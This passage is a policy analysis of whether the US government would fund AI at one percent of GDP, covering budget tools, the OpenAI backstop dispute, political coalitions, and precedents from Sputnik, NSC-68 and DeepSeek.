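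Some supporters of a public project care more about who would control the technology than about beating China. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a partnership between the United States, its allies and private companies, and argues that it could be more legitimate, more secure and less prone to misuse than a project run by large technology companies or by one country. The partners would start with a pilot and gradually invest more if it worked. Sharing the cost would reduce the amount each legislature had to approve.

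Belfield also expected the largest training runs to require hundreds of billions of dollars of cumulative investment by 2030, too much for all but the richest companies and states. But at least four companies now each invest more than $130 billion a year, so cost is not yet a strong reason for governments to step in.

### Buying a technology without owning it

Dean Ball, a policy analyst who later advised the Trump White House on AI, responded to the commission within days in Hyperdimensional's *Questions, Unasked and Unanswered*. He noted that the terms "AGI" and "Manhattan Project" seemed to appear nowhere else in the nearly 800-page report. He suspected that some of its writers had inserted the recommendation to see how people would react.

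Ball mainly asked whether AGI would be more like a nuclear weapon or more like electricity. Modern armies depend on electricity and computers, but mostly as general tools that make other weapons possible, and a Manhattan Project for electricity would have made little sense. He also asked whether a race would favour the United States, since China can build power plants faster and its government could order chips moved to one place. He doubted that giant data centres would be necessary, because the newest models were improving through more computation on each answer as well as in training.

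His practical questions would matter to a committee writing the law. He asked whether the government would merge the leading companies, who would choose between their technical approaches, whether their foreign employees could stay, and whether the public would be allowed to use the result. Federal lawyers were also pursuing competition cases against some of the companies a national project would have to bring together.

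Ball's doubts about giant data centres now look weaker than his others, because companies have since built them at enormous cost. His questions about management still need answers, and Harris and Harris heard similar doubts. Most of the energy, defence and national security specialists they interviewed, including some who worked in the government, thought the government would run such a project badly from day to day.

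Governments usually buy important technologies without owning the companies that make them. The US Air Force flies aircraft built by Boeing and Lockheed Martin, and NASA pays SpaceX to carry astronauts. The Pentagon funded early research on computer networks that led to the internet, but private companies built most of today's internet. As a customer, a government can set security requirements, keep some products secret and block their export. It pays only for what it uses, while other customers help cover development costs.

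Nuclear weapons are the main exception, since the government owns both the weapons and the plants that make them. It hired companies such as DuPont to build and operate wartime plants, but no one else could legally buy the product. If advanced AI becomes as dangerous as nuclear weapons, the government may want the same control, and taxpayers would have to pay for it.

### Help that costs little in the budget

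Congress and the president can help AI companies in several ways that require little or no new appropriation. Most of this help appears in the budget at far less than its face value.

A loan or guarantee is the clearest case. Under a 1990 law, officials record what they expect it to cost the government over its lifetime, in today's money. Ignoring interest, the calculation for a guarantee is roughly:

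expected cost = debt guaranteed × chance of default × share lost in a default − fees

Suppose the government guaranteed $320 billion of data centre debt, with a 10 percent chance of default and half the money lost in a default. The expected cost would be $16 billion, or 0.05 percent of GDP, and fees could reduce it. Congress would have to approve only that cost in advance, although it usually also limits how much debt an agency can guarantee. The Department of Energy already lends under these rules. In November 2025 it announced a $1 billion loan to restart a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, whose power Microsoft had agreed to buy.

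Guarantees can become expensive years after a legislature approves them. If losses exceed the estimate, the Treasury covers the difference under permanent authority, without another vote. If the government had guaranteed $640 billion and lost half of it, the extra cost would be close to one percent of GDP. A legislature could therefore exceed the one percent threshold because of a guarantee it approved when the estimated cost was low.

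The government can also buy shares. In August 2025 it took a stake of about 10 percent in the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion, using money that Congress had already approved for chip factories and secure chip production. Officials normally record the full price of shares when the government pays for them, even though it may later sell them at a profit. A stake is therefore harder to finance than a guarantee of the same size.

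Purchase contracts also need appropriations, but they give the government something it can use. In July 2025 the Defense Department awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, for a total of at most $800 million, or about 0.0025 percent of GDP. A long contract can still help a company far beyond the yearly payments, because banks will lend against the promised income. But if a long lease amounts to buying a data centre, budget rules require the government to have the full cost approved at the start.

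Tax write-offs need no appropriation. A July 2025 tax law lets companies deduct the full price of computers in the year they buy them, instead of over about six years. A profitable company that buys $100 billion of equipment can deduct an extra $80 billion in the first year, which cuts its tax that year by about $17 billion at the 21 percent rate. It pays most of that $17 billion in later years, when it has no deductions left for the equipment.

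Tax credits are more valuable because companies keep the money. The same law raised the credit for chip factories to 35 percent of their cost. If Congress extended that credit to all AI investment, it would cost about $203 billion at the 2026 level of investment, or 0.6 percent of GDP. If investment matched Goldman's forecast for 2028, the credit would cost 0.98 percent of GDP. Like Germany's price guarantee for solar power, the credit would grow with private investment, and no one would have to vote for the full amount in any year. Most of it would appear as lost revenue, so it would count towards the threshold only under a broad definition of spending. Cash payments to companies that owed too little tax to use the credit would count as spending.

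The last tool is the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government direct private production for national defence. The commission asked for the act's highest priority rating, DX. Hyperdimensional explains that this rating would put the government first in line for chips, electrical transformers and computing time, but would not let it seize companies' property. The government would still pay for what it ordered, but other customers would have to wait.

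The table shows how much $100 billion of each kind of help would add to federal spending. The loan and guarantee figures are calculated using the default rate from the earlier example and no fees.

| $100 billion of help | Federal spending recorded | When |
|---|---|---|
| Loans or guarantees | About $5 billion | As the loans go out; more if losses grow |
| Purchase of shares | $100 billion | When the government pays |
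| Purchase contracts | $100 billion | As companies deliver |
| Immediate write-off of equipment | None; about $17 billion less tax at first | First year, mostly reversed later |
| Priority orders | The price of the goods ordered | On delivery |

Public land is another cheap form of help. In July 2025 the Department of Energy chose four of its sites, in Idaho, Tennessee, Kentucky and South Carolina, where it would invite companies to build and equip AI data centres at their own expense. When companies pay, a president can announce a very large project and claim credit for it without asking Congress for the money, as Trump did in January 2025 with Stargate, a $500 billion data centre plan that OpenAI and its partners meant to fund.

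### The dispute over a federal backstop

In November 2025, a remark by an OpenAI executive tested how Washington would react to the cheapest of these tools. OpenAI had agreed to buy or rent about $1.4 trillion of computing infrastructure over eight years, an average of $175 billion a year. It expected annualized revenue of only about $20 billion by the end of 2025, so it would need to raise a great deal of money.

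On November 5 Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, told a *Wall Street Journal* conference that the company was seeking backing from banks, investment funds and perhaps the government. She used the word "backstop" for a federal guarantee that could lower interest costs and let the company borrow more against the same equipment. On $100 billion of debt, cutting the interest rate from 8 to 5 percent would save $3 billion a year, but taxpayers would take on some of the risk that lenders had been charging for.

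Critics in both parties called this a pre-emptive bailout. Friar wrote the same night that OpenAI was not seeking a backstop and that the word had muddied her point. The next day David Sacks, the president's adviser on AI, ruled out a federal bailout. He said the country had at least five leading AI developers, and if one failed, others would replace it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then wrote that the company did not "have or want government guarantees" for its data centres, and that taxpayers should not rescue companies that make bad decisions.

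Altman added two exceptions. OpenAI had discussed loan guarantees for chip factories in the United States, which he considered different, and he thought governments might build and own computing infrastructure for themselves. In an October 27 letter to the White House, OpenAI had also asked for more than he seemed to want in public. It proposed extending the chip factory tax credit to AI data centres and servers, and offering grants, loans or guarantees to manufacturers of grid equipment.

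The dispute is useful evidence because the White House and OpenAI both rejected a guarantee within two days, even though it would have required little spending at first. Sacks's reasoning also applies to direct grants, since a government with several competing developers doesn't need to save any one of them. But the company had no trouble raising money at the time, and politicians might answer differently after a market crash.

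### Who would gain and who would object?

AI companies would gladly take public money, but many would dislike the conditions. A national project could force them to share research, merge with rivals or stop selling their best models. The strongest companies have the most to lose, while a weaker one might welcome public computing power it couldn't afford itself.

The companies' political spending fits this pattern. Leading the Future, a political fund backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, raised $125 million in 2025 for the 2026 elections. It wanted one national set of AI rules instead of separate state laws. Its first announced target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator running for Congress who had sponsored the state's AI safety law. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who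 favour stronger safeguards. Both groups campaigned on regulation, and neither made a large federal AI budget its central demand.

Chip and power companies would have fewer reservations, because they could sell to a national project as readily as to Google. They now have more customers than they can supply, but they would have a much stronger reason to lobby for public orders if private demand fell.

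State governments have competed for data centres for years, mostly with tax breaks. Virginia, which has more data centres than any other state, gave up $928 million in fiscal 2023 by exempting their equipment from sales tax, according to the state legislature's audit commission. Governors and members of Congress from such states would probably compete for federal sites too. But residents often object to the noise, the power lines and the effect on electricity bills, and surveys show their opposition is growing.

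Electricity bills have already affected elections. In November 2025 two Democrats who had campaigned against rising bills unseated Republicans on the commission that regulates Georgia's main power company. Each won about three-fifths of the vote in a state Trump had carried a year earlier. In March 2026, with congressional elections approaching, the White House had leading AI companies sign a pledge to pay for the extra power their data centres needed. A president trying to show that the industry would cover its own costs could not easily ask taxpayers for $320 billion to help it build.

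The Democrats who won control of Congress that November have their own reasons to refuse. Their leaders had put health care and the cost of living first, and an AI programme would most obviously benefit some of the world's richest companies. By Klein's count, the six largest listed investors in AI infrastructure were together worth about $13.6 trillion, more than two-fifths of US GDP.

Conservatives who worry about the deficit would object to the borrowing, and some would object to public ownership even if it cost nothing. Rand Paul, a Republican senator from Kentucky, called the government's stake in Intel a step toward socialism. Bernie Sanders, an independent senator who votes with the Democrats, supported the stake. He had argued during the 2022 debate over chip subsidies that taxpayers should receive shares in the companies they help.

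Sanders's position could win votes for a programme that gave the public a return. But he has also called for a halt to new data centres because he fears that AI will destroy jobs and concentrate wealth, so supporters of a public stake may not want the government to build faster. They might also get that stake without an appropriation, for example if the government required companies to hand over shares in exchange for tax credits or federal land.

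Safety campaigners disagree about a public AI project. Some think it could slow the commercial race and secure dangerous systems properly. Others fear it would start a military race with China, and some want the government to ban superintelligence. Many in each group would support more money for testing and security, which cost much less than building new models.

A majority for spending one percent of GDP on AI would have to include groups that want different programmes. Adding strict safety rules might win over campaigners but lose some companies, and adding public ownership might win over Sanders but lose Paul. AI companies' wealth doesn't guarantee them a majority even for a request that would cost the government less. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed pause on state AI laws from a tax bill, although much of the industry had supported the pause.

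### Jobs in many districts

Local jobs can keep a technology programme going once it has started. In *The Technology Pork Barrel* (1991), the economists Linda Cohen and Roger Noll examined six federal programmes: a supersonic airliner, communications satellites, the Space Shuttle, a breeder reactor, synthetic fuels and solar cells. They found that members of Congress paid close attention to where the money went. Early research employs few people and so attracts little support, which gives politicians a reason to move quickly to large construction projects, even when the technology isn't ready. Once contractors have hired workers in many districts, Congress finds it hard to cancel a programme, even if its expected benefits have fallen below its cost.

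The Clinch River breeder reactor in Tennessee shows how long a legislature can keep funding a project after the case for it has weakened. It was meant to demonstrate a reactor that produced more nuclear fuel than it used. President Carter tried to cancel it in 1977, after cost estimates had risen and growth in electricity demand had slowed. Congress kept paying until 1983 and spent about $1.7 billion, but the reactor was never finished. Its supporters included Howard Baker, the Tennessee senator who led the Senate's Republicans.

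Cohen and Noll also found that the satellite programme lost its funding even though it was the clearest technical success of the six, partly because companies objected to the government's role in a business they could run themselves. AI companies could make the same complaint about a public laboratory that competed with them.

An AI programme would create many construction jobs but few permanent ones. Virginia's auditors found that a typical data centre employs up to 1,500 people at the peak of construction and only about 50 once it is running. Most of the money would go on equipment, much of it from abroad. In *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*, Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026) found that the investment boom of 2025 added much less to American GDP than its size suggested, because companies in Asia make most of the chips and assemble many of the servers. A rocket built in California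 supported more American jobs per dollar than a data centre filled with Taiwanese chips would.

Congress could require the project to use American factories and spread its data centres across many states. That would win votes, but it would also raise costs and delay the work, because the United States can't yet make enough of the most advanced chips. Spreading out the data centres would make it harder to connect all the chips for a single training run.

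Jobs in members' districts also do more to prolong a programme than to make it very large. The Clinch River project survived for years on a few hundred million dollars a year at most, around 0.01 percent of GDP. Supporters could use these jobs to protect an AI programme of $10 billion or $20 billion from cuts, but a $320 billion programme would take money from other projects that also provide them.

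## Would a rival's breakthrough unlock the money?

A breakthrough by a rival would probably increase US spending on AI, but not to one percent of GDP unless a war followed. After the Soviet Union launched the satellite Sputnik in 1957, federal research spending grew by a third of a percent to one percent of GDP over the next few years, depending on how it is measured. In 1950 a secret report urged the United States to rearm, but military spending rose steeply only after North Korea invaded South Korea. In January 2025, politicians and investors compared a new model from the Chinese company DeepSeek to Sputnik, but Congress provided almost no new money in response.

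In these cases, politicians had to notice the breakthrough, see it as a danger and blame it on too little public spending before Congress paid for a large response. Someone also had to have a plan ready for Congress to fund.

### Sputnik

The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on October 4, 1957. A rocket powerful enough to put a satellite into orbit could also carry a nuclear warhead to an American city, so many experts and journalists treated the launch as a military warning.

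At first, most Americans reacted to Sputnik more calmly than the newspaper coverage suggested. *American Reactions to Crisis* (International Affairs Seminars of Washington, 1958), the record of a meeting held a year after the launch, describes several polls. In one, 13 percent thought the country had fallen dangerously behind, 36 percent thought it was behind but would catch up, and 46 percent thought it was at least level with the Soviet Union. Donald Michael, a social psychologist at the meeting, said that any trauma had occurred in Washington, where officials judged the public's mood from the news coverage.

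Other polls found more fear. According to American Heritage's *Ike Shrugged Off Sputnik* (2017), Gallup found that half of Americans thought the Soviets led in missiles. By early 1958, more than a third thought Soviet missiles could destroy most American cities within hours. These questions were about missiles rather than a satellite, which may explain much of the difference. The news had also got worse. The Soviets had launched a second satellite, with a dog on board, and in December an American rocket had exploded on its launch pad in front of television cameras.

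President Dwight Eisenhower resisted calls for an emergency effort. He refused to summon a special session of Congress, and he told reporters Sputnik did not raise his apprehensions by "one iota". Photographs from U-2 spy planes had convinced him that the Soviets were behind in long-range missiles. He couldn't show the photographs to the public without admitting the planes had violated Soviet airspace.

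In November 1957 a panel of defence experts gave Eisenhower the Gaither Report, which called for about $44 billion in extra military spending over five years, or around 1.5 percent of GDP a year, paid for by borrowing. Newspapers soon obtained the report. Eisenhower's approval rating had fallen from almost 80 percent in late 1956 to 50 percent, but he still rejected most of the plan. A request for more than one percent of GDP therefore failed within months of Sputnik, even though it came from the president's own advisers and Congress wanted to spend more.

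Eisenhower gave way on smaller sums. According to Time's *National Affairs*, his administration abandoned its $38 billion limit on defence spending because of the two Soviet satellites. Congress changed its mind too. Time pointed out that the members blaming Eisenhower for spending too little had cut the defence budget by about $2 billion earlier that year.

In January 1958 Eisenhower asked for roughly $1.3 billion in extra money, a little under 0.3 percent of GDP, mainly for missiles and defences against attack. The House approved the bill by 388 votes to none (Voteview, *85th Congress > House > Vote 104*), and the Senate by 78 to none, four months after the Sputnik launch. Senator Gordon Allott had predicted that Congress would vote more for defence "than can be spent intelligently" (the Press, *Eisenhower Asks For Funds For Missiles*, 1958).

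Congress also created NASA that year and passed the National Defense Education Act, which provided more than $1 billion for science, mathematics and languages, according to The Irish Times' *Will the US respond to AI rivals in the same way* (2025). Spread over four years, $1 billion was about 0.05 percent of GDP a year.

### How much did research spending grow after Sputnik?

The table gives three measures of federal research spending. The first row comes from the U.S. government's *Summary of Outlays for the Conduct of Research and Development*. The other two come from the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES), a federal statistical agency. Obligations are sums that agencies have legally committed to spend.

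| Measure | 1955 | 1957 | 1958 | 1959 | 1960 | 1961 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal research outlays, share of GDP (fiscal years) | 0.5% | 0.6% | 0.7% | 1.3% | 1.4% | 1.7% |
| Federally funded research, share of GDP (calendar years) | 0.82% | 1.31% | 1.45% | 1.56% | 1.64% | n/a |
| Federal research obligations, including buildings (fiscal years) | $2.3 billion | $4.4 billion | $4.9 billion | $7.1 billion | $8.1 billion | $9.6 billion |

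By the first measure, research spending rose by 1.1 percent of GDP in four years. More than half of that increase came in fiscal 1959, when recorded defence research more than doubled. NCSES found no such jump in government-funded research. The Pentagon probably changed what it counted as research that year, so the second measure is a better guide to the trend. By that measure, spending rose by a third of one percent of GDP between 1957 and 1960.

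Sputnik doesn't account for all of that growth either. NCSES's *Federal obligations for research and development, by type of R&D* shows that obligations nearly doubled in the two years before the launch, while the armed forces were developing long-range missiles, and then took about four years to double again.

The military still accounted for nearly four-fifths of federal research outlays in fiscal 1961. Yet total defence spending fell from about 10 percent of GDP in fiscal 1957 to a little over 9 percent in fiscal 1961. Eisenhower also cut planned spending on hospitals and urban development to help pay for the first increases. Much of the response to Sputnik therefore changed what the government bought without raising its spending as a share of GDP.

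An increase of a third of one percent of GDP would be about $105 billion a year in 2026. If all of it went to AI, federal AI spending other than weapons would grow more than tenfold and still reach only about a third of the one percent threshold. But after Sputnik the United States divided the money among missiles, nuclear research, medicine and many other fields. The largest sums for Apollo came after the Soviet Union had also put the first person in space.

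Competition with the Soviet Union helped sustain American spending on space. In a 1967 Harris poll that HuffPost cites, 60 percent of Americans said they would oppose continuing the space programme at its current rate if the Russians were not in space.

### The secret report of 1950

In August 1949, eight years before Sputnik, the Soviet Union made a more dangerous breakthrough when it tested its first atomic bomb, years earlier than Washington had expected. President Harry Truman announced the test the next month, and Mao Zedong's communists then took power in China. Truman decided to develop a hydrogen bomb, but he still proposed to spend only about $13 billion on defence in fiscal 1951.

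On January 31, 1950, Truman ordered a review of national security policy. Paul Nitze, a State Department official, led the review, which produced a secret report known as NSC-68. It warned that the Soviet threat was growing and called for a rapid military build-up. Secretary of State Dean Acheson later wrote that its purpose was to "bludgeon the mass mind of 'top government'", according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *NSC-68 and the Dawn of the Cold War*.

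Truman read NSC-68 in April and did not want to raise taxes or cut other programmes to pay for it. The report gave no total cost, so he asked for an estimate, which delayed a decision. The public had not seen the report, so it could not press him to act on it. When North Korea invaded South Korea on June 25, the government had neither approved the report nor begun to carry it out, according to the Air & Space Forces Association's *The Blueprint for Cold War Defense* (2000).

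The invasion of South Korea changed the budget within months. The Council on Foreign Relations compares Truman's $13 billion proposal with $58 billion for defence in fiscal 1951. The $58 billion must be the amount Congress approved, because total federal spending that year was only about $45 billion. Actual defence spending rose from about 5 percent of GDP in fiscal 1950 to 13 percent in fiscal 1952. Acheson said that "Korea saved us", although historians still argue over how much the war changed American strategy.

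The report gave officials a policy to build on once the Korean War began. After China entered the war in late 1950, defence and budget officials worked out detailed plans for a later version, NSC 68/4. They had the budgets ready for Congress by April 1951, according to the Wilson Center's *Korea and the Fear of World War III*.

Very little of the new money went to research. Federal research outlays stayed at 0.4 percent of GDP from fiscal 1950 to 1952 and reached 0.5 percent in 1953. The armed forces needed soldiers, ammunition and aircraft immediately. A war today might also lead Congress to buy missiles and ships before paying for new AI models, although AI has more immediate military uses than most laboratory research had in 1950.

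### DeepSeek

DeepSeek released its R1 model on January 20, 2025. R1 performed close to the level of leading American models and seemed to have cost far less to develop. DeepSeek's chatbot became one of the most downloaded apps in the United States, and Nvidia's shares fell more than 12 percent, according to the Washington Examiner's *DeepSeek arrival*.

Politicians noticed within a week. On January 27 Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, repeated the comparison with Sputnik and said that "if Congress does not lead the way, we are going to fall behind" (Schumer (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence*). Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, was less worried and thought the country was on the right track but had to stay ahead. Industry figures and lawmakers suggested tighter controls on chip exports, lighter regulation and more research funding, according to Bloomberg Government's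 *China’s DeepSeek AI Model Triggers Urgency, Skepticism on Hill*.

The low reported cost of DeepSeek's model weakened the argument for more spending. President Trump called the company's advances "good because you don't have to spend as much money", according to Fortune (2025). Sputnik had led many politicians to conclude that the Soviet Union was spending more on rockets or spending its money better. DeepSeek's model suggested that a country with less money and fewer chips could nearly catch up, so a member of Congress could reasonably ask whether a larger budget was the right response.

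The comparison with Sputnik was also technically weak. Fist (2025) told a House subcommittee in April, in *Written Testimony of Tim Fist*, that DeepSeek's best work was about eight months behind the most advanced American models. The company relied on American chips and on methods that American researchers had invented. It reported chip costs of $5.6 million for V3, an earlier model, about a tenth of the cost of a comparable American model from eight months before. But the cost of reaching a given level of performance was already falling about fourfold a year across the industry, so DeepSeek was not far ahead of the trend.

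Fist and other witnesses still wanted more public research. According to MeriTalk, one asked Congress to write into law a permanent National AI Research Resource, a programme that gives researchers computing power and data. A federal task force had already designed a full version and estimated its cost at $2.6 billion over six years. That is about $430 million a year, or 0.0014 percent of GDP, far below the one percent threshold.

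The first large spending law after DeepSeek was the tax and spending bill that Trump signed on July 4, 2025. It contained just over $1 billion for AI in the armed forces, according to the National Law Review. The largest item was $450 million for using AI in naval shipbuilding. Another $200 million was for speeding up the Pentagon's financial audits. The American Institute of Physics lists a further $115 million for AI at the nuclear weapons agency and $150 million for AI models at the Department of Energy.

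Those sums total about $1.3 billion, which would be only 0.004 percent of GDP even if agencies had spent it all in one year. Most of the projects had little to do with matching DeepSeek. The $150 million for the Department of Energy came closest to DeepSeek's work, covering the preparation of scientific data and early work on self-improving models for science and engineering.

The wider research budget didn't grow either. Federal research obligations were about $199 billion in both fiscal 2024 and 2025, according to NCSES. The administration proposed cutting the National Science Foundation by 56 percent and the National Institutes of Health by nearly 40 percent. Marginal Revolution's *The Sputnik vs. DeepSeek Moment* (2025) contrasts these proposals with the response to Sputnik, when the foundation's funding tripled in a year. Congress kept research funding roughly level for 2026. The Genesis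 Mission began ten months after DeepSeek released R1 and was funded largely from existing budgets.

Marginal Revolution adds that large technology companies now spend more than $200 billion a year on research, so private work could make up for some of the public cuts. In 1957, by contrast, no company could launch a satellite to answer the Soviets. OpenAI released a new reasoning model 11 days after R1 without needing a vote in Congress.

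### Where each response stopped

The table compares the cases, separating the months before the invasion of South Korea from those after it because the same report had very different effects in each period.

| Case | Did politicians notice? | Did they see a danger? | Did they blame low spending? | Was a plan ready? | Change in spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet bomb and NSC-68, before June 1950 | Yes | Yes | The report did, but Truman resisted | Yes, but without a cost | Little |
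| NSC-68 after the invasion of South Korea | Yes | Yes, a war | Yes | Yes, with detailed budgets by April 1951 | Defence up by about 8 percent of GDP in two years |
| Sputnik, 1957 to 1960 | Yes | Yes in Congress; Eisenhower disagreed | Yes in Congress | Yes, for missiles and education | Research up by about 0.3 percent of GDP |
| DeepSeek, 2025 | Yes | Partly | Mostly no | Only small plans | About 0.004 percent of GDP for AI |

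DeepSeek's release did not raise spending, mainly because few people could attribute its success to a lack of American money. American companies were already investing far more than DeepSeek, and federal policy had concentrated on denying China chips. If a Chinese company instead trained a clearly better model in a data centre larger than any in the United States, supporters of public funding could argue that America had been outspent.

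Even after a rival's breakthrough, supporters of public spending would have to explain why taxpayers should pay when companies could build a larger data centre themselves. Their strongest argument would be that the Chinese state was funding a project no single company could match. Without such a project, Congress could respond more cheaply by speeding up permits for power plants or tightening export controls.

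The plans that already exist when a rival makes a breakthrough also limit how much Congress can spend. At the time of Sputnik, the armed forces already had several missile programmes that could use more money. In January 2025, the largest detailed proposal for civilian AI research was the senators' plan for $32 billion a year, a tenth of the threshold. The call for an AI Manhattan Project two months earlier included no sum. A government could quickly write a larger plan by ordering more chips and data centres, but suppliers would have to be able to deliver them.

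Three cases are too few to prove that a breakthrough can never lead to more spending than this. Eisenhower was unusually able to resist pressure to spend more, because voters trusted a former general on defence and he had secret evidence that the danger was exaggerated. A president who agreed with the Gaither Report might have persuaded Congress to fund much of what it proposed, and spending could then have risen by more than one percent of GDP without a war. But the increase would have gone mainly to missiles and shelters, and other military spending was already far larger than what the government now spends on AI.

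### Do Americans already think China is ahead?

Many Americans already believe that China is ahead of the United States in AI. In June 2026, 36 percent told Pew Research Center that China was more advanced in developing AI, three times the 12 percent who named the United States. Another 18 percent thought the two countries were about equal, and 33 percent weren't sure. A larger share, 49 percent, thought the Soviet Union was ahead in the poll after Sputnik, but the questions and answer choices were different.

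No surge in spending on autonomous weapons or the Genesis Mission has followed. People can believe that China is ahead without thinking about it often or wanting the government to respond.

The groups more likely to think China is ahead in AI are also less likely to care strongly about American leadership. Among Democrats and people who lean Democratic, 43 percent thought China was ahead, compared with 30 percent of Republicans and people who lean Republican, who were more likely to care strongly about leading. Women were also more likely than men to think China was ahead, and less likely to consider American leadership very important. A politician who announced that China had taken the lead would be telling many worried voters something they already believed, and would have to persuade others to care.

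Concern about China leading in AI may have little to do with AI itself. In RAND's 2025 survey, 72 percent of respondents rated their concern about China becoming the world leader in AI at 6 or higher out of 10. People who knew more about AI thought American leadership mattered more, but they were no more worried about a Chinese lead. RAND's researchers think broader views of China probably explain the worry. If so, a crisis over trade or Taiwan could raise support for AI spending more than a better Chinese model would.

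More Americans support developing AI weapons when asked to suppose that other countries have developed them first. Gallup surveyed 3,128 adults from April 25 to May 5, 2025, according to Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them*. When asked whether the United States should develop autonomous weapons that use AI, 39 percent were in favour and 48 percent were opposed. Vigers and Lall's *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts* reports that 53 percent were in favour and 32 percent opposed if other countries developed them first. Strong support also rose by 13 points, to 25 percent.

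A 14-point shift is large enough to turn a minority into a majority. It supports the view that a rival's action can change what voters will accept, even before an attack. In the same survey, 87 percent already thought it at least somewhat likely that foreign governments would use AI to attack the United States within 20 years.

But Gallup asked about developing a type of weapon and gave no price. Congress could satisfy this majority by granting the Pentagon's full request for autonomous warfare and still spend less than a fifth of the threshold. The result is also less relevant to general AI models, which most people encounter as chatbots and may not think of as weapons.

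### Could a software breakthrough be visible enough?

Two months after the first Sputnik launch, only an estimated 4 percent of Americans had seen either Sputnik, according to the 1958 meeting record, even though a satellite seems much easier to notice than a computer program. A survey in Baltimore found that only about 17 percent of people had a realistic idea of what a satellite was, and that share hardly changed after the launch. Most people learned about Sputnik from the news, and they didn't need to understand it for Congress to act.

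A software advance can spread through the news in the same way, and people can also try it for themselves. DeepSeek's app topped both main American app stores, according to RAND, so millions of people could compare it with ChatGPT. The fall in Nvidia's share price gave newspapers a simple measure of DeepSeek's importance. A future model could attract even more attention by solving a famous scientific problem or taking over work that American models couldn't do.

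But DeepSeek's popularity also made it seem less threatening. Americans could use the chatbot for free, whereas they had no use for a Soviet rocket. Consumers might see a rival's best model as a bargain while intelligence officials see it as a danger.

Politicians may not understand what is coming even when they have advance notice. The Soviet government had said several times that it would launch a satellite, and American Heritage quotes a historian who wrote that Sputnik astonished only "the uninformed", among them much of Congress. DeepSeek had published its research too, and Fist told the House subcommittee that its impact still surprised Washington. He wanted the government to hire a team of experts to test foreign models and predict their abilities before they made headlines. Such a team might give Congress more time to prepare, or it might reassure members that a new model was less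 impressive than it looked.

It would be harder to win funding in response to a secret breakthrough. In 1949 American aircraft picked up radioactive dust from the Soviet atomic test, which gave Truman physical evidence he could announce. A model running inside a guarded data centre might leave no comparable trace. China could use the model for military planning or to speed up its research without releasing it, and American officials might learn of it only from a spy or an intercepted message.

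They might then have the same problem as Eisenhower, who couldn't publish his evidence without exposing how he had obtained it. Unlike his photographs, which weakened the case for spending, future intelligence might strengthen it, but the public would still have to trust the president's word. Private briefings for congressional leaders, like those on the atomic bomb, could support only a modest secret programme.

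Congress would also have less time to act on a software breakthrough before the alarm faded. After Sputnik, Congress took four months to pass the extra missile money, even with unanimous votes, and it took about two years to pass the CHIPS Act. American AI companies could match a Chinese model within weeks or months, before a large spending bill reached a vote. The danger would last longer if the rival's lead came from a huge stock of chips or power plants, or if its model was improving itself faster than others could follow.

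A purely software advance could be visible enough to get Congress's attention, as DeepSeek was. It would be less likely to hold that attention long enough for Congress to approve a programme costing one percent of GDP, unless it soon had effects that voters could see outside the software industry.

### Would talks with China prevent a spending race?

Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping discussed AI twice in the autumn of 2026. In September, after a three-day summit in Washington, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents. The summit produced no major breakthrough, but analysts thought its working groups could help keep disputes from getting worse, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

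Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that both leaders had agreed a human should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on AI security risks, while Trump opposed global rules that might hold the technology back. China's account of the meeting described no specific safety mechanism, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

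The talks could make a spending race less likely by weakening the case that China's progress is an emergency. In *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, Ng (2026) reports that Trump praised his "very special relationship" with Xi in Shenzhen. He would struggle to ask Congress a few weeks later for $320 billion to defeat Xi's AI programme. Bessent also said that China was probably many years behind in chips, which is hard to reconcile with a sudden need for public money. If a worrying Chinese system appeared, officials could use the new channel to ask about it before assuming the worst.

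But neither agreement limits how much a country can spend or how capable its models can become. A rule about human control of weapons would still let both governments build as many data centres as they liked. Bessent said that American laboratories had to keep their lead because that was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, and that the military understanding would not affect the competition. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent abroad.

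The good relations may not last. Analysts interviewed for CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) cited the new chip restrictions, an unfinished tariff deal and political changes in Washington as threats. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

For now, the talks probably make a spending race slightly less likely, mainly because they change how the president describes China. The export controls may have a larger effect, because they let the United States compete by slowing China down at almost no cost to the budget. Congress has less reason to fund an expensive race while members believe the controls are working.

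A sudden shock could end that calm even during friendly talks. In the autumn of 1957, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev was speaking of peaceful competition with the West and a summit seemed more likely than a war, but the launch of Sputnik changed the mood in Washington within days.

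## Would an attack, an accident or an economic shock unlock the money?

A disaster involving AI would probably lead to lawsuits, new rules and repair bills before it led to a larger AI programme. Within a week of the attacks of September 11, 2001, Congress approved $40 billion, about 0.4 percent of GDP. An economic shock could cost the government far more than one percent of GDP, but most of the money would go to lenders or people who had lost their jobs, so it wouldn't count as spending on AI. The most likely exception is a crash that leads the government to buy data centres or shares in AI companies.

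### How Congress responded to September 11

The September 11 attacks killed nearly 3,000 people while millions watched on live television. Within three days, the House voted 422 to 0 and the Senate 96 to 0 for $40 billion in emergency money, twice what President George W. Bush had first requested. He signed the bill on September 18, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Terrorism Funding* (2001). The same share of GDP in 2026 would be roughly $120 billion.

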